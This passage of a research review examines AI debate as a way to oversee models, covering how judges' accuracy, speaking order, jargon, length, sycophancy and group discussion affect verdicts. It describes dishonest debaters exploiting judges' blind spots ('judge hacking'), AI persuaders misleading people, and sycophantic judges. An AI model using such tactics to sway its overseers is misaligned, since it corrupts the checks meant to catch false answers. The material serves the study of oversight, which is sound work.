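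Comparing debate with forced consultancy therefore shows how much an opponent protects the judge from an adviser who may be lying. The comparison with open consultancy shows whether debate is worth the extra effort when the adviser is usually sincere. Debate has done well against forced consultancy, but its results against open consultancy are mixed.

### Why debate helps some judges and hurts others

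A judge's starting accuracy explains much of the disagreement between these experiments. Suppose a judge is right with probability *p* before the debate. After it, the judge has abandoned a share *a* of its right answers and corrected a share *c* of its wrong ones. Its accuracy changes by

(1 − *p*)*c* − *pa*

which is positive only if *p* is below *c*/(*c* + *a*). The more a judge knows, the more it has to lose. The table applies this to judges from two of the studies. The two models in it had no assigned belief.

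| Judge | Right before | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, consultancy (Carro and colleagues) | 51.3% | 43.9% | 41.0% | 48.8% |
| People, debate (Carro and colleagues) | 41.3% | 10.5% | 35.2% | 57.6% |
| Mainstream judges, debate (Rahman and colleagues) | 64.2% | 13.4% | 43.4% | 71.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 10.5% | 17.9% | 78.9% |
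| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 1.2% | 43.3% | 90.4% |

In Carro and colleagues' debates, people and Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned the same share of their right answers, 10.5%. This lowered the people's accuracy by about four points and Claude's by nine, because the people had fewer right answers to lose. Claude also corrected a smaller share of its mistakes than the people, who corrected 35%. Even at that rate, Claude's accuracy would have fallen by almost four points overall. If a judge abandons right answers and corrects mistakes at the same rates as the people, debate raises the judge's accuracy if it starts below 77% and lowers it if it starts higher.

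Hiding information from the judge helps debate because it keeps the judge's starting accuracy close to 50% and gives the honest debater a decisive quotation to produce, which makes mistakes easier to correct. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate works best when it supplies facts the judge lacks, and less well when it has to overturn a belief.

A judge's ability also matters, apart from its starting accuracy. GPT-5.2 started at almost the same accuracy as Claude and improved, because it hardly ever gave up a right answer. The three small models started at around 70%, low enough to improve if they had changed right and wrong answers at the same rates as people, but all of them did worse after the debates. They probably could not tell sound arguments from unsound ones. Kenton and colleagues also found that debate helped judges most when they were weaker than the debaters, but not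 too weak.

In Carro and colleagues' debates, prior beliefs seemed to entrench judges most clearly when researchers had assigned those beliefs. Human judges with the false general belief corrected 36% of their wrong answers, compared with 33% for those with the true belief, so there was no clear sign that a false belief made people harder to persuade. Claude Sonnet 4, when told to hold the false belief, corrected only 8% of its wrong answers and abandoned 23 of its 26 right ones. But few people care much whether anybody has photographed a black hole, and they might be harder to persuade on questions that matter more to them.

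## How speaking order, length and style sway judges

A judge with no opinion about a question can still decide it for bad reasons, such as which debater spoke last or sounded more like a lawyer. Researchers have found that such factors sway both people and language models. Some help whichever side uses them, and these do less damage than those that favor the wrong side.

### Four tactics in detective stories

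Liu and colleagues at Brown University built debates around four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent character whom many readers had also suspected. Each debater first set out facts, then made an argument, then gave a rebuttal. The judges had not read the story, so they depended on the debaters for evidence.

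The researchers first produced one plain debate for each of four stories. They then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use one of four tactics: anchoring (building everything around the facts in the debater's own opening), logical fallacies (such as a false choice between two options), professional-sounding jargon, or extra length. They gave each tactic to the culprit's accuser in some debates and to the innocent suspect's accuser in others, with two versions of each. Including the plain debates, this made 17 debates per story, or 68 in total. Each of 369 people then judged one debate, with a small bonus for naming the culprit.

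Counting right answers would not reveal the effect of a tactic, because a tactic that helps both accusers equally leaves average accuracy unchanged. Liu and colleagues therefore recorded which *speaker* used the tactic. Their predictor *X* is +1 if the first speaker used it, −1 if the second speaker did, and 0 if neither did. If *P* is the probability that a judge sides with the first speaker, the model is

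log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = α + β*X*

A positive β means that the tactics win votes for whoever uses them. The estimate was 0.366, which puts *P* at 69.3% when the first speaker uses a tactic and 52.0% when the second speaker does. That gap of about 17 points comes from moving the tactic from one side to the other, so the average gain from using one is half that, 8.6 points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2).

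The raw figures fit this model imperfectly.

| Who used a tactic | Number of judges | Sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 72 | 70.8% |
| The first speaker | 148 | 66.9% |
| The second speaker | 149 | 49.7% |

First speakers did slightly worse with a tactic than without one, so the whole gain came from second speakers. Only 72 people judged the plain debates, so this pattern could be due to chance.

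Extra length moved verdicts by 11.1 points, anchoring by 9.2, jargon by 7.2 and fallacies by 7.1. None of these effects was statistically significant alone, since only about 75 people judged each tactic, and there is no evidence that the four differ in strength. The longer speeches also contained an additional reason, so the result for length is not purely about style.

Before showing the rewritten debates to people, the researchers had six language models judge them. They kept a debate only if at least one model switched towards the side using the tactic and none switched away, and otherwise rewrote it. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates in which the tactic had already swayed a model, and jargon that hasn't been selected this way might sway people less. But training selects speeches in a similar way, by reinforcing the ones that win.

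The opponent's speeches also stayed the same as in the plain debate, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain that the jargon added nothing. The experiment may therefore overstate how well these tactics work in a live debate, against an opponent who notices them and can respond.

Few judges noticed the manipulation. After giving their verdicts, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate reported some bias in it, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain one. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used a tactic. Those who did had sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the others, though some may simply have attributed bias to the side they had voted against. Experience of judging debates did not clearly help, and the most confident judges were right less than half of the time.

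Attention to physical evidence may have helped judges in a story about a stolen necklace. Judges who explained their verdict by physical clues, such as heel marks in a carpet, were right in 29 of 34 cases, compared with 4 of 16 for judges who gave other reasons. But in a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly worse than the rest.

### Who speaks first and who speaks last

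In many debates the two sides take turns, so the second speaker can answer the first's latest point and has the last word. Carro and colleagues (2025) found that this format favoured the second speaker. In five of six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half of 290 debates before a Claude 3.5 Haiku judge. The exception was the pairing of o3, the strongest debater, with Gemini 2.0 Flash, the weakest.

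The second speaker may have won because it had an extra chance to reply, or because the judge gave more weight to what it read last. How the debaters got their sides could also have contributed, since one debater often picked the side that would suit a described judge instead of the real one. If that debater also spoke first, the second speaker would often have been left with the more popular answer.

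Carro and colleagues also ran debates in which both sides wrote at the same time. This let them show the judge each pair of speeches in both orders and average the results. The same method doesn't work when debaters take turns, because a reply makes no sense before the speech it answers.

The people judging in Liu and colleagues' experiment seemed to favour the *first* speaker. They were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. In the plain debates, the gap was wider, 75% against 32%. Liu and colleagues treat this as an effect of order, but they ran each story in only one order. The debater accusing the culprit went first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap could also mean that the stories where that debater went first were easier. Separating these explanations would require running each story in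 both orders.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) did reverse the order, with language models as judges. The models decided 15 appeals from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales, all of which the real judges had disagreed about. Across 20 set-ups, many of them the same model with more or less reasoning, swapping the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in between 11% of cases (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 58% (GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning).

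Some of these judges tended to favour the party listed first, or the one listed second. Mistral Small sided with the first party only 35% of the time. GPT-5-nano did so 51% of the time, so it had no lean, but it changed its verdict in slightly more than half of the cases, about as often as a judge tossing a coin would. In Suttle and Lillis's tables, seven set-ups had a statistically significant lean, two towards the first party and five towards the second. No single rule about who should speak last would therefore be fair with every judge.

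### How easily advocates move machine judges

The main aim of Suttle and Lillis was to measure how much a verdict depends on the skill of the advocates. Four models wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and the researchers paired arguments by different models at random. Since each advocate argued for either party equally often, a judge that ignored the quality of the arguments would let each of them win about half of the time. If two advocates win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* cases against each other, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

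|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

An advocate that wins 75 of 100 cases gives a value of 0.25. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of cases, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%. The averages are slightly inflated because the formula counts any lead as persuasion. If coin tosses decided the roughly 100 cases per pair, the "stronger" advocate would still win about 54% of them on average.

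In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle warns that a persuadable judge favours whoever can afford the best advocates. This concern matters less when two copies of the same model debate.

A judge can seem hard to persuade because it has a firm view of the case or because it cannot tell a good argument from a bad one. To find out which, Suttle and Lillis had each judge decide from the facts alone, then gave it a single argument for the opposite verdict. Gemini 3.1 Pro with a large reasoning budget changed its verdict in only 7% of cases. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning changed its verdict in 82%, although it had been one of the hardest judges to sway when given both sides. In those two-sided cases, it apparently found both arguments convincing and chose almost at random.

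Hearing both sides can also protect a judge from sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, because a debate has no single user's opinion to agree with. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it read the opposing argument by itself, but in 55% when a user gave the argument in reply to its verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy.

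The persuasive arguments may also have been better ones. An advocate given a summary of the arguments from the real case beat the same model without the summary before all four judges tested, although the advantage was usually small. Two law graduates both rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, as the machine judges did. But the machine judges rated GPT-4o's arguments lowest and neither graduate did, and the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 comparisons. As judges, all four Qwen set-ups favoured the advocate who made more arguments, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the one who made fewer. Because these cases have no agreed answer, the experiment cannot show whether skilled advocates led the judges towards or away from the truth.

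*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on judging tasks with known answers, such as whether a comment was toxic or whether an AI had written a text. The researchers then challenged each verdict for up to ten turns. Trivial edits, such as adding random characters to the instructions, changed only 2% to 9% of verdicts. Repeated scripted challenges changed 25% to 71%, and a model that adapted its arguments to the judge's replies changed 62% to 91%. The scripted challenge that worked best at first was a false claim that three independent reviewers disagreed with the judge.

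Between 56% and 63% of the verdict changes after scripted challenges moved away from the right answer, as did 70% of those caused by the adaptive persuader. These figures show that the judges were bad at keeping right verdicts while giving up wrong ones. They don't establish that false arguments had an advantage, because the challenger always opposed the judge's first verdict. If a judge starts out right on 70% of questions and abandons right and wrong verdicts equally readily, 70% of its changes will be mistakes.

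The researchers also picked borderline questions, where verdicts are less stable. On an ordinary sample from one of the datasets, scripted challenges changed verdicts 5 to 13 percentage points less often, but the adaptive persuader was just as effective. No opponent answered the challenges, so the experiment is closer to consultancy than to debate.

### Why AI is so persuasive

People can be persuaded too, and AI now does it better than skilled humans. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. Each persuader tried to change someone's opinion on a British policy question in a text conversation. On a scale from 0 to 100, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points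 more. All but a small part of AI's effect faded within five to ten months.

The AI's advantage over the human debaters came largely from speed and length. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. The AI still led by 4.1 points after the debaters had practised against it, but the lead disappeared when the researchers made its message lengths and delays similar to theirs.

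Longer messages can carry more claims. AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without the length limit and about 12 with it. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. People's sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

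Two copies of a model can write equally fast, and most debate experiments limit the length of speeches. But if judges count claims without checking them, a debater benefits from making as many as the limit allows. Bob may need one sentence to invent a false claim and Alice three to refute it, so even an equal word limit can favour the side making false claims. Verified quotations reduce this advantage, because Bob cannot invent the text of the lease.

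### Whether skill helps the truth

For debate, the important question is whether persuasive skill helps a debater more when it is right than when it is wrong. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a quiz experiment in which persuaders argued for an assigned answer, which was right for some questions and wrong for others. The persuaders were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people paid according to how often they succeeded. The quiz takers earned money for right answers and did not know whether the advice was honest.

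| Persuader | Right answers when arguing for the truth | Right answers when arguing for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
| Paid humans | 78.0% | 62.4% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it argued for the right answer and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for the wrong answer. People followed Claude more often than they followed human persuaders, by 3.5 points when the advice was right and by 10.3 points when it was wrong.

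Much of that difference, which makes AI's extra skill look most useful for lying, comes from comparing percentages. People already followed 85% of the humans' correct advice, which left Claude little room to do better. Claude's odds of being followed were about 1.4 times the humans' for right answers and 1.5 times for wrong ones, so by this measure its extra skill helped both by similar amounts.

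Quiz takers became less willing to accept Claude's wrong answers as the quiz went on, apparently because they had caught it misleading them. A judge who sees many debates might learn the same way, but a judge model that is kept fixed during training cannot.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that truth had an advantage only when people were already confident in their view, and only in conversation. In one of its experiments, the advantage was significant for human persuaders but not for AI. The paper's explanation is that people may find it hard to argue well for something they believe is false. If this is easier for AI, lying is less of a handicap in debate than Irving and colleagues assumed.

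People seem to be misled less when they also hear a reply from the other side. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports that models told to mislead made people believe conspiracy theories more. But after reading a correction of the false claims, people typically believed the theory less than they had at the start. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that more persuasive models made judges more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Judges in the debates also got a reply to false claims, and they could rely on verified quotations as well.

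### Noise and bias

An influence on judges adds noise to their verdicts if both sides can use it equally, and bias if it favours the wrong side. The tactics in Liu and colleagues' experiment added noise, because the researchers gave them to the right and wrong sides equally often. The tactics changed many individual verdicts, but judges were right in 51.5% of the manipulated debates and 51.4% of the plain ones. These judges were close to guessing even without the tactics, so they had little accuracy to lose.

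The same influence on a judge can be noise in one debate format and bias in another. Suppose the honest debater would win 70% of debates if order did not matter, but the judge decides 30% of all debates by siding with whoever spoke second.

| Who speaks second | How often the honest debater wins |
|---|---|
| The honest debater | 79% |
| Either, decided by a coin toss | 64% |
| The dishonest debater | 49% |

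When a coin toss decides the speaking order, the honest debater's lead over the dishonest one falls from 40 points to 28, and the developer needs about twice as many debates to detect that lead equally reliably. If the dishonest debater always speaks second, it wins slightly more often than the honest one, and running more debates only makes the developer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Developers can randomize the speaking order but not the style, which the debaters choose. When one AI proposes an answer and another criticizes it, the order is often fixed too, with the critic speaking last. Any advantage from speaking last then counts against every answer, right or wrong. Like a harsh critic, this advantage does little harm to the proposer's training if right and wrong answers lose the same number of votes.

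Jargon and padding could bias debates toward liars if liars have more use for them. Alice can win the lease debate by quoting one line of Schedule C, and legal terms would take up space she needs for the quotation. Bob has no such line, so he loses nothing by filling his speech with legal terms. But if Alice and Bob are copies of one model that trained on both sides, Alice may have learned to use jargon and padding just as often.

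Liu and colleagues told their debaters which tactics to use, so their experiment cannot show which side would use them more after training. A developer could find out by giving trained debaters questions with known answers, then counting how often each side uses each tactic and how many votes the tactic adds for that side. If jargon gained both sides nine points but appeared mostly in speeches for wrong answers, it would still bias the verdicts toward those answers.

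## What discussion does to groups and to panels of judges

A developer worried about one judge's weaknesses could use several judges and let them talk before they decide. The effects of discussion on human groups are well studied. Groups that already lean one way often lean further after discussion, although groups that hear balanced arguments under a moderator mostly do not. Panels of language models seem to have a different problem, in which judges in the minority give way to the majority.

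### Why like-minded groups become more extreme

In *The Group as a Polarizer of Attitudes*, Moscovici and Zavalloni (1969) had French secondary-school students rate statements about President de Gaulle and about Americans. The students rated each statement alone, discussed it in groups of four until they agreed on a rating, then rated it alone again. They started out favourable to de Gaulle and unfavourable to Americans, and discussion strengthened both attitudes. This shift is called group polarization. It also appeared in the private ratings after the discussion, so the students were not just going along with the others while the group was watching.

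Suppose four neighbours rate a plan to close their street to cars, from −3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly in favour). Their ratings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, an average of 1.5. After discussing the plan, they rate it 1, 2, 3 and 3, an average of 2.25. The group already favoured the plan and now favours it more strongly, so it has polarized by 0.75 points. If all four had settled on 1.5, they would have reached agreement without polarizing. A group that started at −1.5 would polarize by moving closer to −3.

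In politics, polarization usually means two camps moving apart, which group polarization can cause when like-minded people talk mainly to each other. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) recruited about 60 people from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss a climate treaty, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in small groups with others from their own city. The liberals moved left, the conservatives moved right, and members of the same group ended up more alike in their views. Fulay and Roy (2025), in *The Empty Chair*, cite the shift as a warning about deliberation among people who agree. No group included people from both cities, however, so the experiment cannot show how much of the shift came from keeping them apart.

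Psychologists have two main explanations. One is that people hear new arguments, mostly for the side the group already favours. Suppose each of the four neighbours knows two arguments for closing the street that the others have never heard, and all four know the same argument against it. After the discussion, each knows eight arguments for closing it and one against. They have all responded sensibly to what they heard, but a group that leaned the other way would have become just as sure of the opposite view.

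The other explanation is that people compare themselves with others. Many people like to think that they hold the approved view at least as strongly as those around them. The neighbour who said 1 moves up after learning that others said 2 and 3, even if nobody gives a reason. In *Group Polarization*, Isenberg (1986) combined 33 results from 21 articles and concluded that both processes contribute, but that new arguments tend to have the larger effect.

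### How a Deliberative Poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the Deliberative Poll to find out what citizens would think about an issue if they had time to learn about it. The usual procedure has five steps.

1. Researchers draw a random sample of citizens and ask for their opinions in a questionnaire.
2. The organizers give participants a briefing with the case for and against each proposal, after people with opposing views have checked it.
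3. Participants meet, often for a weekend, in small groups with random membership. A trained moderator makes sure that everybody gets to speak and does not take a side.
4. Each group chooses questions for a panel of experts or politicians who disagree with one another, and the panel answers them in front of all the participants.
5. Participants fill in the questionnaire again in private. The groups do not vote or try to agree.

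One of the best-known examples is America in One Room, which brought more than 500 registered voters together near Dallas for a long weekend in 2019 to discuss immigration, health care, the economy, the environment and foreign policy. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) compared them with people who answered the same questions but did not attend. Republicans and Democrats who took part moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most, and came to feel more warmly towards the other party.

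That result concerns the gap between the parties, but group polarization would show up inside each small group. In *Deliberative Distortions?*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) studied 2,601 cases from 21 Deliberative Polls, where each case was one small group's opinions on one issue. They checked whether members became more alike, whether a group's average moved towards the nearer extreme, and whether it moved towards the opinions of socially advantaged members. They found no strong or regular effect of any kind. Members became very slightly more alike, and the averages moved slightly towards the middle. Measurement error could account for some of that movement, because a group that looks extreme by chance in the first questionnaire will usually look less extreme in the second.

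### Which features prevent polarization

The Colorado groups and the Deliberative Polls had different results, but they also differed in membership, briefings, moderators, experts and whether the groups had to agree. Most studies of Deliberative Polls compare the whole event with no event, so it is uncertain how much each part contributes.

Mixed membership is a plausible main safeguard because it brings arguments for both sides into the discussion. The briefing and the panel of experts do the same for a group whose members happen to agree. The private questionnaire at the end is unlikely to be the main safeguard, since Moscovici and Zavalloni also collected private ratings at the end and found polarization in them.

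*Do Discussions in Like-Minded Groups Necessarily Lead to More Extreme Opinions?* (Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund, 2019) compared like-minded groups that talked freely with like-minded groups that had a moderator and rules for a fair discussion. Opinions became more extreme in the groups that talked freely, but the moderator and rules reduced or prevented this.

*Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects* (Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues, 2010) separated the effect of discussion from the effects of the rest of the event. At a Deliberative Poll in New Haven, half of the participants discussed the local airport first and then the sharing of tax revenue between towns. The other half discussed them in the opposite order. The researchers asked for opinions between the two sessions, so they could compare people who had already discussed an issue with people who had only prepared for it. Discussion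 had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which few people had thought about, than on opinions about the airport, already a familiar controversy.

Another remedy is to add the missing side artificially. Fulay and Roy built a tool that listened to a student assembly on campus sustainability and generated characters whose interests the students had overlooked, such as a small business owner worried about costs. The 19 students liked how it prompted discussion, and some of the concerns it raised reached their final questions for experts. The trial had no comparison group, and one student feared that such a tool could become a poor substitute for inviting the people affected. The characters' role was much like that of a debater with an assigned side, since they presented a case that nobody in the room would have made.

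### How debaters and judges compare with poll participants

A judge in an AI debate, unlike a debater, is in a similar position to a participant in a Deliberative Poll. The judge and the participant both hear advocates for each side and can change their minds before giving a final answer.

| | Poll participant | Debater with an assigned side | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | Own opinion | Set by the experimenter | Own opinion, if any |
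| Can change position | Yes | No | Yes |
| Who presents the other side | Briefing, experts and other participants | The opponent | One of the debaters |
| Discusses with equals | Yes, with a moderator | No | Usually not |
| Final answer | Private, with no reward | Usually none | A verdict that may set the debaters' rewards |

Deliberative Polls give little reason to expect debaters to become more moderate, because nobody asks a debater to reconsider, and one that did would still have to argue for its side. Two opponents also differ from a like-minded group, whose average can move further in one direction. When Prasad and Nguyen's debaters both raised their bets, they moved apart.

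Debate gives the judge some of the protection that balanced briefings offer. If the shopkeeper already suspects that she has to stay, talking with friends who agree would mostly give her more reasons to think so. In the debate, Alice and Bob get the same number of words, whatever the shopkeeper thinks.

Giving each side equal time also has a drawback when the question has a right answer, as in a debate about the lease, because half of the speeches then support the wrong one. Equal time is fair in a Deliberative Poll because its questions usually have no agreed answer.

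### The case for a jury

In most AI debate experiments, a single judge gives the verdict. In *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*, Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) propose juries instead. They argue, according to Carro and colleagues (2026), that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that a diverse jury might reduce this risk.

The danger is greatest when debaters decide what the judge will see. In the prime-counting game, they narrow a large dispute to one number. If the judge always made the same mistake about numbers ending in 7, a dishonest debater would try to steer the dispute towards one of them. A judge who is right 99% of the time could then be wrong in most of the debates that matter. Voudouris and colleagues therefore think it crucial to consider how judges do on the worst claims a debater can reach, not only on an average claim.

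The mathematical argument for juries is the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose each judge is right with probability *p*, and one judge's mistakes tell us nothing about another's. A majority of three judges is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

If *p* is 60%, this comes to 64.8%. As the jury grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% if *p* is above 50%, but zero if *p* is below 50%, which is why *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (2022) says the theorem rests "on a knife's edge".

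A jury can go wrong even when its members are right more often than not, if the same questions tend to mislead them. In the table below, every judge is right 60% of the time overall. In the middle column, each judge has a 60% chance of being right on every question. In the last column, each judge has an 80% chance on six questions out of ten and a 30% chance on the other four.

| Number of judges | Majority right, all questions equally hard | Majority right, some questions misleading |
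|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 62.4% |
| 7 | 71.0% | 63.0% |
| 101 | 98% | 60.0% |

When some questions are misleading, a very large jury gets almost all of those wrong and almost all of the ordinary ones right. Adding more judges of the same kind makes those errors more certain. Training a debater on the jury's verdicts would also reward it for finding arguments that turn ordinary questions into misleading ones.

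Diversity among judges helps if an argument that fools one judge is no more likely to fool the others. Suppose a false argument has a 20% chance of fooling each judge. If the judges are copies that all respond the same way, it fools the whole jury 20% of the time. If their responses are independent, it fools a majority of three judges 10.4% of the time and a majority of seven 3.3% of the time. Training would still favour whatever arguments won over a majority, so a jury might slow judge hacking but not end it.

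### When people vote and when they talk

Carro and colleagues tested these ideas on their debates about unfamiliar science. To see what voting would do, they sorted 216 people who had judged debates alone into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. Group members never met or saw each other's votes.

In a simple vote among three judges, the answer with two votes wins. In a confidence-weighted vote, each judge's confidence is the weight of their vote. If one judge chooses the first answer with a confidence of 90, and the other two choose the second with confidences of 55 and 30, the first answer wins by 90 to 85.

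| Voting rule | Groups right before the debate | Groups right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 31 of 72 (43.1%) | 45 of 72 (62.5%) |
| Weighted by confidence | 33 of 72 (45.8%) | 47 of 72 (65.3%) |

The weighted vote gave the highest accuracy of any arrangement with human judges, but it was right in only two more groups than the simple vote, which could easily be due to chance. With both kinds of vote, accuracy rose 19 percentage points between the first answers and the second. Most of that gain came from the debate. Of the 216 people, 43 switched to the right answer and 15 away from it, a net improvement of 13 points before any votes were counted.

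Voting seems to have improved accuracy about as much as the jury theorem predicts. Of all the people who read a debate about the question they answered, 58.6% were right afterwards. A majority of three independent judges with that accuracy would be right 62.8% of the time, close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found. But the 72 groups included only some of those people, and grouping them differently would have given slightly different results.

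The votes also depended heavily on what each group's members believed at the start. After the debate, simple majorities were right in 83.3% of the groups where most members had started with the true general belief, and in 41.7% of those where most had started with the false one. A developer who does not know the answer cannot choose judges by whether they already believe it, and may do best to mix people with different beliefs so that no single error dominates.

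In another part of the experiment, 127 judges read a debate, gave an answer and then discussed the debate with others in an online chat. Each chat had two to four judges and a coordinator, who posted neutral prompts and closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. As in a Deliberative Poll, the judges gave their final answers separately and did not have to agree.

The judges were right 63.0% of the time after reading the debate and 62.2% after discussing it. Only 13 changed their answers during the discussion, six towards the right answer and seven away from it. Recording an answer just before the discussion may have made them less willing to change it, as it did for the students in Deutsch and Gerard's study.

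The discussion raised people's average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1 without making them more accurate. A developer who let judges talk to each other and then kept only the confident verdicts could keep more wrong ones.

Carro and colleagues chose short discussions partly because Navajas and colleagues (2018) had found that even one minute of talk in small groups improved people's collective accuracy. In that study, people estimated quantities, so a group could combine a guess that was too high with one that was too low. A judge choosing between two statements can't settle on an answer in between, which may be one reason discussion helped less here.

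Another 105 people each read a debate and then joined a chat with two language models, one arguing for each statement. They did not know who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy was 54.3% before the chat and 57.1% after it, which was not a significant change. For them, the chat was close to a second, shorter debate, since a model defended each side.

The models did worse in these chats. Those with the true general belief were right 98.8% of the time after reading the debate, but only 88.4% of the time after talking to the opposing model and the person. Discussion made some of them give up an answer that the debate had helped them find.

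### Panels of language models

For the model panels, Carro and colleagues gave each judge either the true or the false general belief. Panels of three were split two to one, and panels of seven were split four to three. Half of the panels had a majority with the true belief, so we would expect accuracy near 50% if the judges kept to their instructions.

Some panels contained only copies of Claude Sonnet 4. In the diverse panels, the judges came from five models by three companies, and each judge had a random background, such as a religion and a political affiliation. Each judge read the debate and answered alone. In some panels, the judges then discussed the debate for three rounds and answered again.

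| Panel | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies, simple vote | 50.5% | 53.8% | no discussion |
| Seven copies, simple vote | 52.5% | 56.3% | no discussion |
| Three copies, had to agree | 50.8% | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 51.1% | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Three diverse judges, free to disagree | 59.9% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
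| Seven diverse judges, free to disagree | 61.3% | 58.3% | 64.3% |

The figures count individual judges for panels that were free to disagree, and the panel's decision for the others. Accuracy changed by a statistically significant amount during discussion in only two cases, falling when three copies had to agree and rising in diverse panels of seven. The debate produced no significant gain under either kind of vote, and panels of seven did not end up significantly more accurate than panels of three.

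The loss from forced agreement came mostly from panels whose majority had the true belief. Their accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9% during discussion. Deadlock may explain some of this drop, because Carro and colleagues counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree. About 16 of the 386 panels failed to agree, and the discussions led to a net loss of 19 right decisions. Even so, a developer who needs a verdict from every panel would do better to take a vote than to insist on agreement.

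The gain in diverse panels of seven is encouraging but hard to interpret. Their accuracy fell three points after the debate and then rose six points after discussion, so they ended only three points above where they started. The diverse panels also differed from the others in both their models and their invented backgrounds, and either could explain the gain. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, so a simple vote might have worked as well as discussion.

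Another possibility is that some judges in the diverse panels did not hold firmly to the false belief. The models could already answer many of the questions correctly, and GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had abandoned a false belief fairly readily when judging alone. One such judge could have given the right answer, and the others could have adopted it during the discussion. This could not happen on a question that none of the models could already answer.

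Confidence was a poor guide to which model judges to trust. Models were more confident in answers that fitted the belief in their instructions, whether or not those answers were right. When a judge with the false belief chose the right answer, it was usually less confident. People's confidence was more informative, so a voting rule that works for people may not work for models.

Letting model judges debate one another can also spread the biases that affect a single judge. *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested for several of these, including a preference for longer answers, sensitivity to the order of answers, and a bandwagon effect, the tendency to favour what others are said to prefer. When the judges debated, their biases rose sharply after the first round and stayed high. A setup in which a separate model reviewed the judges' opinions was more resistant to these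 biases.

### Conformity is different from polarization

Carro and colleagues mainly saw judges in their model panels conform to the majority's answer. In the panels of three copies that were free to disagree, minority judges changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for majority judges. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

Being right did little to stop minority judges from switching. In the panels of three copies that were free to disagree, minority judges with the true belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while those with the false belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. In diverse panels of three, the pattern was reversed, with rates of 18.7% and 25.8%. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive than true ones when the judges are copies, which would be bad for debate. But the difference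 among copies was not significant in the panels of three, and the reversal was clear only in panels of seven.

Giving way to a majority can be reasonable. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and make independent mistakes. If two agree and the third disagrees, the two have a 60% chance of being right, so the third should change its answer. In Carro and colleagues' panels, the researchers chose which belief would have the majority, and half the time they chose the false one. The size of the majority therefore contained no information about the truth, but the minority judges had no way to know this.

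Conformity can look like polarization if we only track a group's average. Suppose the four neighbours rate the plan to close their street at −2, 2, 2 and 2, an average of 1. If the one opponent gives in and also says 2, the average rises to 2, further in the direction the group already favoured, but nobody who favoured the plan has become more extreme. In Moscovici and Zavalloni's kind of polarization, a group can become more extreme even if all its members began on the same side.

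The two are especially hard to separate when the verdict is yes or no, because a judge who has already chosen "yes" cannot choose it more strongly. Judges' confidence is a partial check. In the panels of copies that were free to disagree, judges who kept their answers during discussion became about two points more confident, which could be a faint sign of polarization. But discussion in these panels did not bring average confidence back to its pre-debate level.

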